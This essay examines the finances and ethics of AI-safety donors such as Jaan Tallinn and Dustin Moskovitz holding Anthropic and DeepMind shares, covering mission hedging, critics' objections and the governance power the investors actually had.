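|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| about 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

AI shares are the better holding unless fast AI destroys nearly nine tenths of the value of a safety dollar. Most of this advantage comes from their tenfold return rather than hedging. An asset's score is its average return times the average value of a safety dollar, plus the covariance of the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together. When a safety dollar is worth 1 in both futures, the covariance is zero, and AI shares score higher only because they earn more on average, which is a reason for any investor to own them.

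Few assets stay that cheap for long. If other investors also expect a good chance of a tenfold gain, they bid the price up until the gain shrinks. Suppose AI shares now return 2.5 times the investment in the fast future and 0.5 times in the slow one, so that they average 1.5, the same as the index fund. If a safety dollar is worth 1 in both futures, the two assets are equally valuable. If it is worth 2 in the fast future, AI shares have an average value of 2.75, compared with 2.25 for the index fund. If it is worth 0.5 in the fast future, AI shares average 0.88 and the index fund 1.13.

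The tenfold example resembles buying into Anthropic in 2021, when the company had no product and few investors wanted it. The second example is closer to the decision an owner faces in December 2026. The price paid in 2021 no longer matters, because the owner could sell today and buy something else. Keeping the shares makes sense only if the owner thinks that money for safety work will be worth more if AI develops quickly, or that the stock market still underestimates AI.

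Other donors make the first of these less likely. The value of a dollar given to AI safety depends partly on how much other money is available, and many people who might give to AI safety own AI shares. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity and that the company plans a benefit fund with 5% of its shares. If even a small part of this goes to safety, the field will have the most money in the same futures in which Tallinn is richest.

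Economists often assume that the value of each further dollar falls in proportion to the total available. Under that assumption, if fast AI doubles the need for safety work but makes the total budget ten times larger, a safety dollar is worth 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 in the fast future. AI shares still beat the index fund at 2021 prices, but in the second example they lose by 0.5 to 0.9. A donor who expects this would do better to own assets that other donors don't.

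The formula also treats its probabilities as fixed, which is reasonable for someone buying a few shares in an oil company. But an investor who leads an AI lab's first funding round may make fast AI progress more likely, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

Mission hedging also fails if the shares don't rise when AI advances. Ordinary technology companies earn money from advertising, phones and much else, and the profits from a breakthrough may go to a company that the donor doesn't own.

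In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), Dickens examined how the value of safety money changes with AI progress, how unpredictable that progress is, and how closely an investor could track it. Using three rough measures of progress (the AI industry's revenue, scores on machine-learning tests, and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive), he estimated a standard deviation of between 4% and 20%, which is fairly steady compared with the stock market. He thought a simple portfolio of AI-related shares would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, where 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none. A financial contract that paid out directly on AI progress would probably cost too much.

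Under most of the assumptions Dickens tried, putting a little more money into AI shares as a hedge was worse than putting it into a diversified portfolio and borrowing to enlarge it. Borrowing lets a donor take more risk without buying more AI shares. The result also depends on how one models the value of money for safety work, and Dickens rated the conclusion only as likely. He considered AI shares only as a hedge and left open whether they are a good investment for other reasons.

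The estimate of 0.3 may be too low for Anthropic. Dickens was writing in 2022, when almost no publicly traded company worked only on AI. Anthropic's revenue comes almost entirely from its models, so its shares should follow AI progress more closely than Google's do. Still, a single laboratory can lose customers to a competitor while the field advances quickly, which would leave its owners with less money even though the risks from AI were just as great.

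### What the investors have given

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn made a giving commitment for each year from 2020 to 2024. For 2024, he promised at least the value of 20,000 Ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reports that this came to $42 million and that his donations paid for $51 million of grants, plus $2 million for administration and grant-making software. The five-year pledge has ended, though he continues to give. Because he tied his target to the price of Ether, it rose and fell with that price, which has no obvious connection to the need for AI safety work.

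Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles most of Tallinn's grants, estimate how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant (*v* in the formula), and Tallinn adds his own estimates. The track totals in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* add up to about $34.3 million, mostly for reducing AI risk. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, and the middle of that range is less than 0.2% of Tallinn's estimated $18 billion. The fund announced the range before Anthropic's listing, so it is weak evidence of what he will do with the new wealth.

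Moskovitz and Tuna give far more, mainly through Good Ventures on the advice of Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

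Some of that money came from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If outside donors also supplied a fifth of the AI safety money, the couple's share that year was about $280 million. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because outside donors may prefer other causes.

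The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, gives donation figures for two more of Anthropic's early investors. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026, though the $100 million may include money for its other causes, such as animal welfare. Eric Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses based on public information.

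| Donor or adviser | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected | Main sources of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $51M, all grants | About $34M through his fund | $20M to $40M through his fund | Skype, cryptocurrency, other investments |
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | Over $1B | Facebook and Asana, plus outside donors |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No figure | About $30M | About $100M | Not public |
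| Schmidt Sciences | No figure | About $10M | About $20M | Google |

Little of this giving can be shown to have come from shares in DeepMind or Anthropic. Tallinn was already a well-known donor when Kahn profiled him in November 2020, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic made him a billionaire only later (Forbes.kz, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ["How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"], 2026). He did get cash for his DeepMind shares in 2014, but even the highest estimate of the proceeds would cover only about an eighth of his 2024 grants.

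Moskovitz's money came from Facebook and from Asana, the project-management company he founded in 2008. Coacci estimates his personal fortune at $10 billion and says the couple have put another $10 billion into Good Ventures. That would cover $1 billion of grants a year for a long time without any Anthropic shares. Their Anthropic stake is held by a nonprofit that is meant to reinvest the returns.

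Macroscopic may be the exception. It had about $200 million in 2022, so it can't give away $100 million a year for long unless its investments have grown a great deal. Anthropic is the most likely source of that growth, but Macroscopic also invests in other companies and may have found new donors.

The financial argument depends mostly on future spending. So far, donors who became rich elsewhere have paid for nearly all of the safety work described here, and the owners of the Anthropic shares have barely begun to spend their large holdings.

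### Selling the shares, and the risk of owning one company

Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq exchange, so the difficulty of selling them is a much weaker objection to keeping them than it used to be, although early investors in a newly listed company often have to agree not to sell for several months. Anthropic was private for most of the time that these donors have owned shares in it. A private company's shares can be hard to sell because they have no public price and the company usually has to approve the buyer. Even then the objection wasn't decisive, since FTX's bankruptcy estate found buyers for its Anthropic stock.

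The size of the holdings isn't much of an obstacle to selling them. A donor wouldn't need to sell $18 billion of shares in a week, which would push the price down. Tallinn's $18 billion stake would last 18 years at a constant price if he sold $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Knowing when to start is harder. An owner who waits for the danger to become obvious could be too late to sell, because in a crisis caused by AI, markets may be closed or governments may have taken control of the laboratories.

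The more serious objection to keeping the shares is that it concentrates a donor's wealth in one company. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. By the following afternoon, the shares had fallen nearly a quarter from their opening price. If Tallinn has about 185 million shares, his holding lost $4.9 billion on paper in those two days, nearly a hundred times what he gave away in 2024.

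Portfolio theory gives a rough idea of how much of this risk the hedging argument can justify. Assume that the value of safety money rises in step with AI progress, and that each doubling of a donor's wealth adds the same amount of good. Then hedging is a reason to hold an extra fraction of the portfolio in AI shares, on top of whatever the donor would hold for profit:

extra fraction = correlation × (volatility of AI progress ÷ volatility of the shares)

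Volatility here means the standard deviation of yearly changes. With Dickens's highest figures, a correlation of 0.3 and a volatility of 20% for AI progress, and a volatility of 30% for a basket of AI shares, the extra fraction is 0.3 × 20 ÷ 30, or 20% of the portfolio. A single company's shares usually swing more. If Anthropic's volatility is 60% and its correlation with AI progress is a generous 0.8, the extra fraction is about 27%. Most of Tallinn's wealth appears to be in Anthropic, so hedging alone can't explain keeping all of it. He would also have to expect the shares to beat the market.

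A donor might reply that the cause as a whole should be diversified, so one donor can take a big risk if the others don't. That argument was reasonable when Tallinn supplied a small part of the field's money. It is less convincing now that his fortune is roughly as large as Moskovitz and Tuna's, and the other new donors are likely to be Anthropic's own founders and employees.

A hedge helps pay for safety work only if its owner is still solvent and still wants to give when the money arrives. FTX's Anthropic shares rose, as expected under the hedging argument, but the gain went to FTX's creditors and not to the Future Fund.

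### Whether safety work can use the money

More money will do little if there is nobody to hire. In the comments on Tallinn's 2024 overview, a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending everything before advanced AI arrived. He had none, and wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on". Yet in the overview he described his fund's money as "ridiculously contested", and he was experimenting with ways to get applicants to raise money from others too. Both can be true because a fund with $35 million may have to turn away dozens of good small projects, while a donor with $18 billion would run out of them quickly.

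Coefficient Giving has faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Early in 2025 it concluded that technical safety research now had enough useful lines of research but too little funding and talent. It more than tripled its grants for that work, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. By 2026 it was limited mainly by its own staff time, and it thought the field had more promising projects than people to work on them.

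Money can relieve some of this shortage. Safety researchers can often earn millions of dollars a year at the big AI companies, and a well-funded nonprofit can narrow the gap in pay. Donors can also pay for computing power, which lets the same number of researchers run more experiments. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. These sums show that a few organisations can now take very large grants, though it is too early to know how much good research the money will buy.

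Training new people takes longer. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. A donor who had kept the $250,000 in shares until 2026 would have had more money, but couldn't have used it to make up for seven years of missed training.

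Coefficient Giving thinks that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is an argument for giving sooner. Suppose a dollar for safety work in two years is worth 60% of a dollar now. Keeping the shares would do more good than selling them now only if they rose by more than two thirds in that time, or about 29% a year.

Anthropic's shares have easily passed that test so far. The company's valuation rose nearly sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, although dilution made the gain per share somewhat smaller. A donor who waited could do more good than one who sold at the start, unless the value of a dollar spent on safety fell by more than 90% in those 14 months. Another sixteenfold rise from the first day's closing value would make Anthropic worth about $20 trillion, several times as much as any company has ever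 been worth.

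## The case against investing

Rising share prices help the cause only if buying the shares didn't increase the danger from AI. Some people who fear AI as much as Tallinn does think it did. One of them, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round in 2021. He remembers a valuation of $1 billion. If that is right, the $124 million raised bought 11% or 12% of the company.

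Dai and other critics make four main objections, and an investor could answer one without answering the others. Donors' support may have helped start another competitor, and their names may have drawn worried researchers to it. Some critics think nobody should finance this work whatever the results, and others think a careful company becomes less careful as it grows.

### Another competitor

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, gave the most detailed version of the first objection in 2025. He called Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, meaning that they sped up AI while giving safety as the reason. He argued that early money and goodwill from donors worried about AI risk helped the company get started, and that it then became a strong rival to OpenAI and Google. In his view, the added competition left less time to solve alignment,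 and Anthropic's safety research has not made up for that loss.

Ellen's evidence begins at OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips still counted as large scale and some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. The founders also published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters, and competitors learned from them where to spend. Anyone who invested in Anthropic in 2021 was therefore backing people who had arguably already sped up the field.

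In 2023 Anthropic pitched new investors on building a model ten times as capable as any then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Ellen concedes that none of Anthropic's releases up to 2025 was far ahead of its rivals' and that the company had been less reckless than OpenAI, but he doesn't think that is good enough.

Anthropic's safety work has to make up for any research time the company takes away by speeding up AI development. Suppose 1,000 people elsewhere work on safety, and Anthropic's existence brings dangerous AI forward by six months. Those people lose 500 person-years of work before it arrives. A hundred safety researchers at Anthropic could replace that in five years, but only if they would otherwise have done nothing for safety. If they would have worked on safety anyway, and access to a frontier model makes them 50% more productive, the gain is only 250 person-years.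 The second case is probably closer to the truth, because many of Anthropic's early researchers came from the safety field. However, a year of work on a model that resembles the dangerous ones may be worth several years on a weak one.

People who defend Anthropic's founding rely heavily on that last point. They expect useful alignment research to come mostly from people who work with the newest models, and they think that if everyone who worries about AI refused to take part, AI might be delayed only briefly. Some add that a delay can backfire, because chips get cheaper every year and a field that starts later can scale up faster, leaving less time to adapt. Ellen answers that heavy use of chips also leads manufacturers to build more of them. More fundamentally, he doubts that anyone can keep a system much more capable than people under control for long. Someone who shares that doubt would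 see very little value in safety research at Anthropic and would welcome even a short delay.

A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 told Ellen that many of his factual claims were wrong, and questioned the reliability of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, from which Ellen took much of the history. The researcher claimed to know a good deal that isn't public, and said they would have quit years ago if they had reached Ellen's conclusions. That is some evidence from a well-informed person, but outsiders can't check it.

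Tallinn replies that the founders could easily have raised the same sum from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. Ellen largely agreed, saying they could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. If both are right about the market in 2021, the donors' money did little to speed anything up, and the objection has to rest on the donors' endorsement.

### A trusted name

Dai refused to invest mainly because he didn't want to signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from a private document about scaling. Anthropic had invited a number of people from effective altruism and related circles to invest, and it seemed to Dai that the company did so to gain their implicit approval. As he recalls the terms, investors like him couldn't have voted themselves, because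 the manager of a pooled fund would have cast all their votes. That makes it less likely that the company wanted their oversight, although start-ups often use such funds for convenience.

This objection holds only if people took the investors' names as a sign that the company was safe, acted on that belief, and were mistaken. The first two are at least believable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and a company of a few dozen people depends heavily on whom it can hire. Tallinn himself finds it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure. But the founders were also well known in that community, so many recruits could judge them without looking at a list of shareholders.

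Critics also say that such backing helped Anthropic reassure governments, though the investors' role in this is much less clear. In September 2023 the company published a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stricter safeguards for stronger models. Before its AI summit that autumn, the British government asked the leading companies to describe such policies. In California, Anthropic opposed the first version of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster instead of enforcing precautions beforehand. It gave cautious support to an amended bill, which the governor then vetoed.

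Anthropic's reputation for caution may well have given its objections to the bill more force. But the company had earned much of that reputation through its own research and public statements, and not all of the donors took its side. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others, called Anthropic's handling of the bill "a cynical procedural move".

It is hard for an investor to avoid signalling approval by saying publicly that a purchase is not an endorsement. A company can leave its critics out of the next funding round, and an owner loses money if the criticism works. Tallinn has come fairly close, since he has criticised the whole industry while owning part of it. Ellen suggested that investors publish their worries before they buy, so that engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for, but nobody seems to have done so in 2021. Tallinn says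 that the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate, and that he discussed the decision with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

### Things nobody should pay for

Some endowments refuse to own tobacco shares even though their refusal doesn't stop anyone smoking. The equivalent argument about AI goes like this:

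1. Building AI that may escape control puts everyone's life at risk, and hardly any of those people have agreed to it.
2. Imposing such a risk is wrong even if somebody else would otherwise impose it.
3. A person who knowingly buys new shares in the company takes part in the wrong.

Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, objects to all the frontier companies on roughly these grounds. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. He also denies that such a system is inevitable. Dai refused partly for a similar reason, as he didn't want any personal part in work that he thought raised the risk of catastrophe.

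People at Anthropic accept much of the first premise. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. The dispute is over the second premise. If owning the shares lowered the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, since about 8 billion people are alive. A rule forbidding the purchase would then be difficult to defend to the people it leaves in more danger, who would presumably want the investor to buy.

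A defender of the rule can answer that estimates like this would excuse almost anything, and that the investor making the estimate stands to become very rich. These are good reasons to distrust the estimate, but they don't show that the purchase would be wrong if the estimate were right. The strict version of the objection therefore depends on a moral belief that evidence about Anthropic can't settle.

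Employees face a similar choice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. An employee in that position can at least choose which part of the company's work to do, whereas money from new shares goes into the general budget and pays for the chips as well as the safety team.

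Tallinn concedes more to a less absolute version of the argument, based on what would happen if everyone in the investor's position made the same choice. He called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, in which, roughly, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A company can easily replace one missing investor. If all the worried donors had refused together, and had told engineers why, Anthropic might have found it much harder to hire. Ellen thinks they should have done this, but admits they would have alienated the founders and given up any influence over them, as well as the profits.

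Dai, whose refusal prompted Tallinn's concession, doesn't rely on the theory. He suspects people's decisions are too loosely connected for one person's choice to determine anyone else's, and he prefers ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. On that view, the donors would have needed an actual agreement to refuse jointly, and there is no sign that anyone tried to arrange one in 2021.

### How a careful company changes

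The fourth objection is that commercial pressure will change Anthropic even if it began with the right intentions. A company has to keep training larger models to stay at the frontier, and that soon costs more than worried donors can pay. It turns to investors who want a return and to the cloud companies that own the chips, and they gain influence over its decisions. It also loses ground to competitors when it delays, so it loosens the promises that made it different.

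Ellen sees this happening three times. DeepMind sold itself to Google. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they distrusted Google, then took Microsoft's money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and took $8 billion from Amazon. The repetition makes the pattern look less like an accident, though the cases aren't really independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic each began partly as a reaction to the company before.

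In a leaked memo to staff about taking money from Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give such investors "soft power" over the company. He proposed finding out how much they would invest without conditions, and refusing if they asked for conditions. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with the defence contractor Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Ellen thinks a company that put safety first would not have done this.

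Anthropic has revised some of its safety promises. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having publicly defined the fourth, and explained that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old rule. Moskovitz reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen got much the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Some employees later described not advancing the frontier as a priority of that period and not a commitment. If Moskovitz, one of the first investors, misunderstood something so important, either he had heard a vague assurance or the company had changed its mind, and in both cases he would have been better off with a written commitment.

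Anthropic later amended another core safety principle as competition grew. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her criticism differs somewhat from that of the other critics, because she thinks Anthropic's policies were inadequate from the start and focused too little on the harm that chatbots do now. If she is right, the early investors misjudged the company, and less of the problem is due to later pressure.

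Anthropic replies that commercial success is part of its plan. A spokesperson told Nolan that it seeks a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI carefully and still prosper, so that others have to compete on safety. OpenAI and DeepMind did publish scaling policies soon after Anthropic's, although the British government's request makes it hard to say who deserves the credit. The researcher who joined in 2021 also pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint a majority of its board, though they may not use that power.

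This reply would be stronger if Anthropic had set a level of danger or competitive pressure at which it would drop out of the race to the top. Without one, its leaders can defend almost any release as necessary to keep their influence. The critics' argument also has a weakness. If every company at the frontier must behave this way, a boycott by a few donors would only have changed which companies did it, and governments would still have to set the rules.

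### The break in 2026

These arguments had mostly stayed within a small community until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives" and asked other staff to reconsider their work. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Euronews' *'A gamble with our lives'* (2026) connects the timing with a summer of failures to contain AI systems and a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI.

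Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether he is right about the danger. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the risk of extinction but kept working at the company.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had resigned earlier that year, citing conflicts with the organisation's values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees.

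On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters in San Francisco. Coxon spoke to the crowd, which demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Police arrested four people there, and protesters also met in New York, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

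Steven Adler did safety research at OpenAI and later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler was describing people he knows, so his remark doesn't establish how common this opinion is, and plenty of people who worry about AI still work at Anthropic or approve of it. But in 2021 worried researchers were the company's natural allies. An investor who bought shares partly to give that community an ally among the leading AI developers now has to consider that some of its members see Anthropic as the main threat.

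### Buying, holding and the conduct of the company

Some objections apply only to the original purchase, while others are reasons for an owner to sell now.

| Objection | Buying new shares in 2021 or 2022 | Still holding them in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It helped start a competitor | Wrong if the company would otherwise have started later or smaller | Hardly affected, since the company has long since spent the money |
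| It lent a trusted name | Wrong if the investor's name brought in recruits who would have stayed away | Wrong mainly if the owner stays silent |
| Nobody should finance it | Wrong | Wrong |
| The company was bound to change | Wrong only if the investor could have seen it coming | Wrong if the owner's reason for holding is that the company is careful |

If Tallinn sold his shares, the money would come from another investor, and Anthropic would lose nothing directly. A very large sale could lower the share price, making it a little more expensive for the company to raise money or pay its staff in stock. That effect is small compared with the one the early backing may have had.

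Only the third objection plainly requires a donor to sell, and it raises the question of what to do with the profit. A strict critic would want Tallinn to sell his shares at once but could hardly object if he spent the proceeds on safety. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit, which wouldn't satisfy such a critic because the nonprofit still owns part of a frontier laboratory. Dai doesn't regret missing a gain that a questioner once put at 350 times the investment. He finds it hard to identify anyone he could trust to spend that much on AI without doing more harm than good.

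The fourth objection is mostly about Anthropic's managers and its later investors, who supplied more than 99% of the money. How much it counts against the early donors depends on what they could have known. By 2021, Google owned DeepMind and OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, so anyone buying Anthropic's shares had two warnings. There had been no such warnings when Tallinn bought into DeepMind, before 2014.

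## Did the shares give their owners power over the companies?

Tallinn had more formal power at DeepMind, as a director, than he has had at Anthropic. But the influence argument depends on whether some decision came out differently because the investor was there. An investor can hold votes for ten years without changing a result, and someone with no votes might still persuade the chief executive not to go ahead with a release. Counting votes and board seats therefore can't establish whether the investors had influence, but it does show what they could have forced the companies to do and what they could only ask for.

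### DeepMind: one director and one per cent

Semafor describes Tallinn as a DeepMind board member, while other accounts call him an investor and adviser. Both can be right, because directors of a young company spend much of their time advising it. It isn't clear when he left the board, but any power that came from his shares ended when Google bought the company in January 2014. As sole owner, Google could then appoint and dismiss directors.

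The sale to Google was probably the biggest decision DeepMind made while Tallinn owned part of it, and a holder of 1% could do very little about it. Under English law, it takes more than 25% of the votes to block a change to a company's constitution. Tallinn could in principle have refused to sell his own shares, but start-ups usually have a "drag-along" clause, which lets a large enough majority force everybody else to sell on the same terms. Even without one, a bidder who has acquired 90% of a British company can usually force the remaining shareholders to sell.

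Tallinn's vote as a director counted for more, since a board has only a few members. But directors have to act for the shareholders as a whole, and Google was offering those shareholders a large profit. He could have argued that Google was the wrong owner, and perhaps he did, but he couldn't have stopped the sale alone.

Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, he told Hassabis in late 2013 that Larry Page, who then ran Google, shouldn't control the future of AI. He and another investor, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money for a rival purchase but failed. Musk was also a shareholder, and far richer than Tallinn. If he couldn't stop the sale, a smaller investor probably couldn't have either.

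### The ethics board

As a safety condition of the sale, Suleyman and Hassabis required Google to set up an internal ethics board to oversee AI work across all its divisions, according to a Forbes article by Jillian D'Onfro that Mind Matters (2019) quotes. The founders had more bargaining power than an investor who was selling a 1% stake and leaving, because Google was buying DeepMind largely for its researchers and needed the founders to stay and work.

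Tallinn may still have encouraged the founders. He knew them well, and it is the sort of condition he would have wanted. But they didn't need an investor to tell them about the danger, since Shane Legg had discussed the risks of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, before DeepMind existed.

The board seems to have achieved very little. Isaacson describes a safety council, apparently the same body, that met only once, at the offices of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk was a member, and Page, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt (then Google's chairman, and later an investor in Anthropic) and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. Musk and Hoffman were soon among OpenAI's backers. This angered Hassabis, according to a passage from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*. The passage says he had invited the two men in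 good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them "to double-cross him".

A former shareholder did get inside access after the sale, but that access affected the course of AI by giving DeepMind a competitor. Google had agreed to the board without giving any outsider the power to make it meet. DeepMind's old investors could have complained in public when the board lapsed, but they had no shares left and no contract to enforce.

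### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's managers later tried to regain some control by asking Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so letting part of it go made no financial sense. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be Google executives.

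In 2021, DeepMind's leaders failed to get independence from Google, which funded the laboratory, even though they ran it and employed some of the best researchers in the field. Donors who buy into a laboratory have most reason to fear this kind of control by an owner, and the early investors' shares gave them no protection against it. Those investors had left the company seven years earlier.

DeepMind's shareholders might have had more influence before the sale if enough of them had refused to back it without a written safety agreement that an outside body could enforce. A large block of them would have had to risk losing a very good price. Tallinn held only about 1% of the shares, so he would have had to persuade many others, most of whom had presumably invested to make money.

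### Who chose Anthropic's directors

Anthropic announced its first funding round a month after those talks collapsed. In a company that young, the founders usually elect most of the directors with their shares, and the investors in a round often get to elect one. Tallinn would therefore have had influence as lead investor, as well as a friend, when he recommended Luke Muehlhauser, whom he trusted to speak for his concerns. Muehlhauser joined the board. This is the clearest case of one of these donors getting something he wanted from Anthropic, though he got a director he trusted rather than a particular decision.

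Moskovitz was a board observer. Whether Tallinn was one too is less certain. An observer may have more influence than a director if the chief executive listens more to the observer, but the company can ignore an observer without taking any formal step.

The early investors did not keep their place on the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that when the company closed its Series C in 2023, it created a new board seat to be elected by "the Series C and subsequent investors". Anyone who had bought only in the first two rounds had no vote for that seat, which went to Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the company's charter, describes a board of five with no seat reserved for Series A investors. A trust would soon elect three directors, certain preferred shareholders one and the common shareholders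 one.

Muehlhauser appears to have left in 2024, at about the time the trust chose its first director. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board's members in October 2026, and he isn't among them. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that common shareholders filled, and Razavi still held the investors' seat. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had left a fourth seat empty since May. With an even number of directors, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

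The investors who got real powers at Anthropic were later ones. loops notes that under an earlier version of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred shareholders' director. A separate, unpublished agreement listed those decisions. The arrangement gave Razavi a say that no representative of Tallinn or Moskovitz is known to have had.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

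The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board comes from Class T stock, a special class that carries the right to elect directors but no share of the profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this right was meant to grow from one of five directors to two and then three. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of the four seats needs an additional approval.

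The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times. In late 2026 the four trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
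- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

None of the trustees is an alignment researcher. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth place has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trust that is supposed to restrain managers looks weaker when one of its members becomes a manager, though the move doesn't show that Cuéllar was too close to the company while a trustee.

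The trust doesn't represent Anthropic's investors, though an investor worried about AI risk would probably like it, and one may have suggested something similar to the founders. Its trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, so Tallinn would presumably have to give up his shares before he could serve. Anthropic therefore relies most on people who own none of it to protect its long-term mission, which is nearly the opposite of relying on careful owners to keep the company careful.

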